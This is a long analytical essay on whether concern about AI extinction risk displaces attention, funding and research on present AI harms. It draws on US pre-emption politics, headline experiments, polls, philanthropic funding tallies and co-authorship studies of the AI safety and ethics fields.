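### The fight over federal pre-emption

The broadest alliance formed to defend states' power to enforce their own AI laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. Unions, civil rights organisations, child-safety campaigners, state attorneys general of both parties, AI safety groups and Amodei opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final effort to remove it, had accepted a compromise but then rejected it because she thought it would not protect children and creative artists.

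Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to enforce. Trump's order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. He also asked his advisers to draft federal legislation that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

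Opposing pre-emption was easier than agreeing on a single bill because each group was protecting its own state law. The groups didn't have to give up anything for one another or settle whether discrimination or loss of control deserved more attention. The alliance is evidence that supporters of the two agendas share a political interest in letting states regulate, but not that they want the same regulation.

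The coalition could also split over the terms of a federal law that pre-empts state AI laws. An exemption for child safety would give parents' groups less reason to object, and a national standard for frontier models might satisfy many safety advocates. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level". People harmed by biased hiring software would then have fewer allies in defending laws like Colorado's. Wiener's coalition had already accepted a smaller version of pre-emption, since SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models and lets the state accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict.

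Congress had still not produced a federal framework in August 2026, when OpenAI described the states' laws as a possible basis for a national standard. The states kept legislating, with Illinois passing an audit law and California considering bills on AI auditors and automated firing. If Congress builds on the state laws, it can draw on detailed and very similar rules on catastrophic risk from California, New York and Illinois. The states agree less on discrimination, and the president has already attacked Colorado's law on the subject.

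## Does talk of extinction crowd out concern for present harms?

The votes and endorsements in California cannot show what legislators or voters would have cared about if nobody had warned of extinction. Critics say that such warnings draw attention away from present harms, and Buolamwini said they draw legislators' time away too. People who agree on little else make this argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer challenges. The philosophers Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) list him beside Timnit Gebru among those who make the argument, and observe that scepticism about existential risk has had wide media coverage but little rigorous treatment.

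Most critics asserted that talk of extinction crowds out concern for present harms without explaining how. But in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can become fixed on one subject. Even if attention is limited, though, worry about extinction could displace worry about house prices or football rather than about AI's present harms, or, as Häggström suggested, increase the total attention paid to AI's dangers.

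### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people recruited through an online panel. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. Three each read five headlines, with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

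Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. In the third experiment, which used all three measures, participants rated present harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood. They rated both kinds of harm about equally for impact, which is odd if they were picturing extinction.

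The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, which is the test of whether they distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
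|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

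The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Testing many hypotheses produces some apparent effects by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi, who had registered 69, also adjusted the values upwards.

Six of the seven effects are positive, so concern about present harms mostly rose a little or stayed the same. The only clear rise, in the first experiment, came from a question that Hoes and Gilardi later thought had mixed up likelihood and impact.

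The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. It is the largest effect in the table, and it is the effect distraction would produce, since a biased hiring tool may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. After adjustment, it narrowly misses significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the larger third experiment partly to check the earlier results, and it did not reproduce the drop. Its effect and P value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall in perceived impact among those participants was probably small. But the third experiment had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement, while those in the second rated one of each kind. Either difference might explain why the results differed, and so might chance.

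In the body of the paper, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. That wording describes these numbers more accurately than their title does. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

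### What the experiments leave open

Participants using a rating scale can give every danger a nine, but the critics are concerned with which danger people put first when they have to choose. The earlier experiments also included rankings and a petition for responsible AI development, which come closer to measuring this, but the article reports results only for the three ratings.

The experiments also measured the effect of five more headlines after a year of similar coverage. By February 2024, the control group had had ample opportunity to hear about the pause letter and the extinction statement. If these had already shifted people's priorities, the shift would have been present in all four groups, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Each participant also read alone and answered soon afterwards, whereas the Noema essay describes people copying what others pay attention to over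 months.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the result counts against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis about individuals but leaves open how talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The International AI Safety Report's decision to drop bias is an example of how such a gap might open, and a survey of readers would not detect it.

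Nobody appears to have published a replication or a formal reply. The most notable response came from Arvind Narayanan, an early critic of the extinction statement. He praised the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy had been distracted. In his view, the two communities had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. The California coalition and the fight against pre-emption fit his account, but the British institute's narrower remit fits it less well.

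### Searches, followers and laws after 2022

In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald looked for displacement outside the laboratory by asking whether interest in present harms fell after warnings of extinction surged in spring 2023. He used five kinds of evidence and called each weak by itself. He posted the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources, and disclosed that he worked in AI governance, closer to the safety side.

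As evidence on policy, Grunewald cited Biden's order, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and bills introduced in Congress on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and Biden's order imposed binding duties mainly on developers of the largest models. Grunewald conceded that the British summit was evidence against his view, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with extinction-related matters. He thought this evidence weaker because an international meeting has good reason to discuss global dangers.

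His most detailed indicator was Google searches. He compared the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge of extinction warnings with the months after the surge. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviations, a measure of how much a series usually varies. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 and for algorithmic bias by 0.5, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Interest in AI as a whole was also changing, so he built a statistical model to separate its effect from that of the warnings.

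For ten of Grunewald's 14 topics, the estimated effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. The effect was positive for searches for Emily Bender (+0.4) and the Algorithmic Justice League (+0.3), and negative for copyright (−0.3) and "AI ethics" (−0.1). Grunewald named only copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but the interval for "AI ethics" in his table, −0.24 to −0.02, is also entirely below zero. Since the increases were for a critic and a campaigning organisation and the decreases were for subjects, the debate may have made its participants better known without increasing interest in what they study.

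The same doubt applies to Grunewald's count of Twitter followers. Critics such as Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before, with sudden jumps around that time. Some of those followers may have come for their attacks on the extinction warnings. He also found that two foundations were still funding organisations that work on present harms, but foundations can take many months to change what they fund.

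His last indicator was a comparison with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that concern about climate catastrophe distracts from vanishing birds or overfishing. He doubted this comparison because he suspected that few environmentalists care only about present damage, and that those who do also complain of distraction.

This evidence lacks a counterfactual. ChatGPT made the public far more interested in AI, so searches for algorithmic bias could rise and still rise less than they would have without the extinction warnings. Grunewald acknowledged this problem and tried to address it with his model. The model works only if the unmeasured influences on each topic are independent of one another, and he accepted that they probably are not. A lawsuit or a new AI model could raise interest in several topics at once. The data also end in 2023, before the suits over GPT-4o and the agent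 attacks.

Grunewald ended by doubting that the question of distraction mattered much. He thought the real disagreement was about how large the risks are, and that agreement on that would end the argument about distraction. He is right that how much attention people are willing to divert from other causes depends on how likely they think extinction is. But the "address both" reply includes a factual claim that concern about extinction takes nothing away from other causes, and people who agree about the size of the risks would still want to know whether that is true.

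### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), by the Seismic Foundation and its collaborators, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Repeated choices show how strongly people prefer one message to another, whereas people using rating scales often score everything highly.

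Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The results favour present harms over catastrophic ones only in part. Messages about inequality and mental health also did badly, and those about weapons of mass destruction did better than either. One mental health message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered its theme's average. The six themes did not include discrimination or wrongful accusation, so the test did not measure responses to the harms at the centre of AI ethics. Participants also did not have to sign or send anything. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up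 to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues want a public movement that will lead to rules against catastrophic risk, so they are not neutral about the result. They argue that campaigners should start with harms people recognise, then push for remedies such as testing before release, audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which also work against larger dangers. They accept that such a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots.

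Their advice weighs against the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If extinction moves the public least of the six themes, it is unlikely to crowd out concern for the others. Safety campaigners would then have a reason to talk more about children and jobs. That would give critics a new reason for suspicion, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warned of people who invoke the other side's concerns as cover.

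Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement of May 2023 and barely changed with the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news of Adam Raine's death brought a surge in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little then, which the researchers attribute to the suicide story. They warn that search data are volatile, but in this case a present harm seems to have drawn some attention towards the catastrophic one.

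### Polls during the alarm of 2026

Talk of extinction reached far more people in 2026 than when Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking in a survey of 2,051 adults that month. Misuse and loss of control can both be catastrophic, so neither poll's comparison separates catastrophic from present harms.

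A poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that October comes closer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 54% a high risk of greater inequality and 33% a high risk of human extinction. The gap between that 33% and Quinnipiac's 73% shows how much the results depend on wording, because people can be concerned about something they do not think very probable.

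Concern about everyday harm did not fall as the warnings spread. Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the attack on Hugging Face and the laboratories' calls to slow down. According to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026), Pew Research found that the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. These trends have the same weakness as Grunewald's, since nobody knows how much worry about jobs would have risen with fewer warnings.

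The October poll also suggests that the two worries go together. Among Democrats, 66% saw a high risk of greater inequality and 40% a high risk of extinction. The figures were 57% and 34% among independents, and 36% and 24% among Republicans. Party loyalty may explain much of this, since President Trump has called the warnings a hoax and Democrats tend to worry more about inequality anyway. But if people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers, the groups most afraid of extinction should have been less concerned about inequality, when in fact they were more concerned.

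## Money: who funds work on which harms

Polls from 2026 suggest that people became more worried about present and catastrophic AI harms at the same time, but a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two groups. Two sets of private donors fund much of the work on these harms outside companies and governments. One, centred on the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, supports work on catastrophic risk. The other, Humanity AI, is a coalition of ten American foundations that want people to have more say over how AI affects them. None of the ten appears among the main funders of AI safety.

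### Funders of work on catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, makes grants and advises donors. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

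Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Twelve days after a first conversation, the grantmakers approved $10 million for an institute that would draw mathematicians into AI safety. They say their main constraint is staff time.

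An informal tally of AI safety funders from the summer of 2026, which relies on public information and a good deal of estimation, gives these amounts:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
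| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Smaller funds | Up to $20 million | Up to $25 million |

The total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some of this money may be counted twice, because the funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026.

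The funders' own pages confirm the larger amounts only roughly. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 is about $50 million lower than the tally's, perhaps because the tally counted every public grant from two of Coefficient's funds, including grants for other kinds of work. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, reported in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it had directed more than $50 million in 2025, but that included work on nuclear weapons as well as AI. The tally's $350 million for Longview in 2026 is an extrapolation. It doubles the $177 million rise in Longview's published running total during the first half of the year, so an unusually large gift in the spring would count twice.

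The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is hard to put on either side. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers model safety, biological threats and safer tools for young users. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) adds that the wider $1 billion plan is meant to soften AI's effects on jobs and on mental health, especially children's. Some of the $250 million in the table may therefore go to harms like those alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits, which makes the foundation one of the few large funders whose budget addresses both. But its wealth is a stake in OpenAI worth around $130 billion, so researchers who accept its money to study chatbots will rely on a funder whose wealth depends on ChatGPT's success.

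### Humanity AI

Ten foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025) said they aimed to reduce wealthy developers' control over the technology. The partners include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the partners will make grants in one or more of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The security area includes holding builders of driverless cars and automated lending systems to high standards.

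The partners put only part of the money into a common fund. They also make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, such as the $10 million announced in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the $500 million the foundations have spent.

In May 2026 the common fund announced a first round of "more than $18 million", but it awarded only $8 million and reserved $10 million for an open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million. The AI Now Institute and DAIR each received $500,000, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had fought to keep discrimination on the EU code's list of risks. (The Omidyar Network's version omits DAIR, but it gives its names only as examples.) The $3 million goes to AI Civics, a project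 led by the research institute Data & Society that will begin with community discussions of AI in libraries. Other recipients include the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists, and Kinfolk Tech, which works on art and collective memory.

Humanity AI (2026) opened the call for the remaining $10 million on 10 September, with a deadline of 21 October. It does not seem to have named any winners by the end of November. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years to American projects led by the people AI affects. Projects must concern education, work and the economy, or the arts and humanities, and cannot be mainly research.

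A coalition of workers fighting surveillance by their employer could apply. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have applied with their study of the hospital algorithm, because it was research and health care is not one of the three areas. The call also offers little to other scientists who want to measure bias in a new system. Work on software that decides who gets welfare benefits does not fit easily into any of the three areas either. These limits apply only to the open call, and the partners can still fund such work themselves.

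### How large the gap is

Spread evenly over five years, Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year. Donors to AI safety gave about 5.5 times that in 2025 and, if the forecasts hold, will have given about 18 times that in 2026. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety funders in 2025, against a fifth of Humanity AI's pledge | $550 million | $100 million | 5.5 |
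| All safety funders in 2026, against a fifth of the pledge | $1.8 billion | $100 million | 18 |
| Coefficient Giving alone in 2026, against a fifth of the pledge | $1 billion | $100 million | 10 |
| All safety funders in 2025, against the whole pledge, made that year | $550 million | $500 million | 1.1 |
| Coefficient Giving in August 2026, against Humanity AI's first pooled awards | $352 million | $8 million | 44 |

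The two extreme ratios are misleading. The 1.1 comes from counting a $500 million pledge as grants, although most of the money has not yet been distributed. The 44 comes from comparing an exceptional month with one small fund, leaving out what the ten foundations give separately.

The middle figures need correcting too. Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money, so its grants to Redwood and Epoch add at least $138 million to the 2026 figure, but the two will receive only about $58 million a year. Humanity AI's average includes money for teaching, journalism and the arts, only some of which concerns harm that AI has done. If half of it did, the ratio for 2026 would be 36.

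The most serious gap in the data is that they can miss grants for work on discrimination, surveillance and workers' rights. The ten foundations and many others made such grants before Humanity AI existed and still do, often under headings that do not mention AI. These grants would have to total $1.7 billion a year to match the safety funders in 2026. The Ford Foundation has an endowment of $16 billion, and American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which for Ford would be around $800 million for all its causes, from poverty to the arts. The other foundations would have to make AI a large part of their work for the sums to match, and nothing suggests that they have. The imbalance in 2026 is therefore very probably real, but it is less certain for 2025, when the difference was $450 million.

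Even the size of AI safety philanthropy is uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they gave $450–750 million. But Coefficient Giving, which had described its giving as a large share of the field's funding, later reported committing only $168 million for 2024. It may have counted policy work in the estimate but not in its own total. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so a ratio for any one year could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

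An eighteenfold gap in funding does not mean eighteen times as much research, because research costs different amounts in the two fields. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries high enough to attract top talent, while interviewing families accused of fraud costs far less.

### Public money

Brauner and Chan wanted more public money for both agendas, since companies may cut such work when markets turn.

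Much of the public money for frontier risks is easy to see because it goes to bodies created to work on them. The British institute and its American counterpart have combined budgets of about $90 million a year, which would add little to the ratio for 2026. Governments also contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund the British institute launched in July 2025 with partners from industry, venture capital and philanthropy.

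A comparable total for present harms is harder to assemble. Universities and research councils fund studies of bias through ordinary grants in computer science, law, medicine and sociology, and no single body adds them up. A tally of grants would also leave out government spending on enforcement, such as the Dutch data protection authority's investigation of Toeslagen. Courts and civil rights agencies do similar work. Counting all of this would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

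The worry about markets now applies to philanthropy as well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. She pointed out that this makes independent scrutiny of AI companies dependent on their valuations. Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents with support from Coefficient Giving. Future support of this kind could shrink if OpenAI's shares fell, so a scandal that damaged the company could also reduce the money available to investigate it. Public funding has its own weaknesses, as the revoked American order showed, but it does not depend on the share prices of the companies being investigated.

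### Was the money diverted?

Müller and Spielkamp, with their co-author Michele Loi, argue that calculations about speculative disasters redirect money from harms happening now. They say that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. As evidence they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman systems, and the Alignment Project. They also suspect that existential risk takes up much of AI companies' own alignment funding, at the expense of problems such as emotional manipulation.

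These figures support the charge of imbalance only in part, because the paper gives no total for work on present harms to compare them with. Its evidence about companies comes from job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not reveal budgets. Its political explanation, that longtermist ethics focuses on risks that do not threaten current business models, is also too simple. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities, and any of these could cost AI companies a great deal.

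The claim of diversion depends on what the donors would have done otherwise. For Tuna and Moskovitz, the best evidence is what else they fund. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they had given away more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health, including malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would provide $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 for programmes recommended by GiveWell, a global health charity evaluator. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expected to commit to its AI safety portfolio in 2026.

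If Tuna and Moskovitz had never worried about AI, their money would most likely have paid for more mosquito nets. They have supported cheap, proven ways to help people now and work against potential catastrophes, and a campaign against biased hiring software fits neither category very well. Their giving counts against Müller and Spielkamp's claim that longtermist frameworks are designed to override present concerns. They fund both immediate and distant causes, though they have not chosen AI's present harms as their immediate cause. A funder can support both by dividing its budget among moral outlooks instead of ranking every cause on one scale.

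A critic can accept this and still argue that donors who care enough about AI to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it should spend some of that money on people whom AI is already harming. That argument is reasonable, but it differs from the claim that these donors took the money from someone else. The record of their giving does not support that claim.

Diversion is more plausible among donors who have not yet settled on a cause. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving had directed over $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the year before. Coefficient Giving's partnerships team advises more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety, and it invites anyone who could give $250,000 a year to get in touch. A technology executive who is uneasy about AI and wants to help might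 support either DAIR or Redwood, depending on who advises them first.

Coefficient Giving argues to such donors that AI safety is underfunded relative to the scale of its risks, and it uses the comparison with climate change to support this. The comparison persuades only people who already accept a particular estimate of those risks. The other side could also use it, since on the same figures climate philanthropy is at least 90 times larger than Humanity AI's yearly average.

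Its other reasons are more practical and do not depend on the size of the risk. Policy groups are more credible when their donors match their politics or region, so a conservative group benefits from conservative funders. Good Ventures declines some grants that its advisers consider outstanding. Many grantees also want only a minority of their income from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Coefficient Giving estimates that outside donors can therefore find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures now funds.

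None of these is a reason for a donor to choose catastrophic risk over discrimination. But the matching arrangement gives a new donor to AI safety extra influence, and small groups working on present harms can rarely offer anything similar. Humanity AI is also looking for more funders, so the two efforts may well approach some of the same people. Records of what new donors supported before receiving advice would help show whether either effort draws money from the other, but few donors publish them.

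The totals so far suggest that the warnings of 2023 did not reduce funding for work on present harms. Ten foundations made the Humanity AI pledge more than two years after the extinction statement, and wider alarm about AI may have helped them agree on it. But that pledge is a fixed sum, while Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety were on course to grow sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Funding for both kinds of harm can therefore rise while the share going to present harms falls, which would support the critics' complaint about proportion.

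Philanthropy can also divert tax money. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that American taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of every dollar that the country's wealthiest people donate, because the donors pay less tax. Reich, in *“Charitable Giving” Isn't What You Think*, argues that the deduction lets the very rich replace public priorities with their own, and expects the AI boom to bring far more such giving. This objection applies to Humanity AI's founders as well as the safety donors. The lost tax would not necessarily have paid for work on bias, since in 2025 federal officials were removing AI fairness from the skills they wanted in their research partners.

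New donors may change the balance of funding more than any argument among current donors. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If Berger's projection of $40 billion a year were right, 1% of it would be $400 million, four times Humanity AI's yearly average. The projection is only a model, and people who made their fortunes at a company founded to build AI safely may favour the agenda they know. But the lawsuits over GPT-4o, as well as the attack on Hugging Face, may also influence their choices.

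## Staff and access: who works on which harms

What researchers publish, and with whom, is a more direct test of the "address both" reply than how funders divide their budgets. A foundation can fund work on both kinds of harm through two groups that never meet, but a researcher who believes that present and catastrophic harms share causes has a reason to read the other field and work with people in it.

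### What researchers write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for that kind of contact in 3,555 papers. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

They scored papers from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how far a paper deals with the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it does so in passing, 3 if it discusses the field's positions, and 4 if those positions are its main subject. Integration is how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field's framing or treats the other field only as an opponent to discredit, 2 if it borrows a topic or technique in passing, 3 if it explicitly argues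 that the two fields' concerns are connected, and 4 if it offers a joint definition, method or proposal that serves both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales produce four classes.

| Class | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
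| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna read and scored every paper except 19 whose full text was unavailable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare classes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good.

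Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are a weaker check than they look because the scores were no longer independent. The sizes of the small classes are therefore uncertain, though the size of the large class is much more certain. Even if the model had missed as many engaged papers as it found, more than 90% would still be disengaged.

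The second class in the table is meant to capture what critics suspect "both" amounts to in practice. The scores pick out a slightly different group, papers that argue the two fields' concerns are connected but hardly discuss the other field's work. Many quick versions of the "address both" reply still fit that description. Only 72 papers, about 2% of the total, fall into this class. Researchers more often fail to mention the other field at all, as in some 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers.

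Among the few papers that engage with the other field, safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall into either of the two high-integration classes. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, for instance by arguing that fear of losing control presumes abilities that deployed systems often lack. Critics could reply that rejecting a framing at least involves reading the other side's arguments.

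Between 42% and 50% of papers in the three rare classes, which reach across the divide, treat discrimination as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But 18% to 25% of them offer techniques for measuring or reducing unfair outcomes, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. These papers tend to cite discrimination as a harm without offering new ways to prevent it. The differences are not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so they are only weak evidence that the critics are right.

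Researchers who don't discuss the other field's concerns are not always neglecting them. In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), the same two researchers read 383 safety papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail on mislabelled or corrupted data. They had searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which partly explains the result. Someone who works on mislabelled data has little reason to discuss either racism or extinction. Because much of the field studies faults in systems that people already use, a count of "AI safety" papers or staff does not show how many people work on catastrophe.

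### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in the author's papers, excluded anyone with only one paper, and linked each pair of the remaining 4,564 authors who had written a paper together.

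Roytburg and Miller's main measure, homophily, is the share of links that join two people of the same class. If a network has ten links, and five join safety authors to each other, three join ethics authors to each other and two cross between the fields, its homophily is 80%. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1%. If people had picked co-authors without regard to class, the figure would have been roughly 38%, or 51% with mixed authors left out, so chance alone doesn't explain the separation.

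They go further and write that more than four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That is too strong. The rate is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall rate can hardly exceed both unless links between two mixed authors (those who work on both) count as within one class, or mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, are left out.

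Roytburg and Miller also asked how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. Imagine that three safety authors have each written with Dana, and that Dana has written with two ethics authors. Every shortest chain of co-authors from one side to the other runs through Dana, and if she changes subject the two sides lose contact. In the real network, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. (The abstract speaks of 5% of papers, but the result concerns authors.)

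This is less alarming than it looks. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, so that "safety" and "ethics" meant nothing, the same 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the dependence comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people write with many others, so little of it is specific to these two fields.

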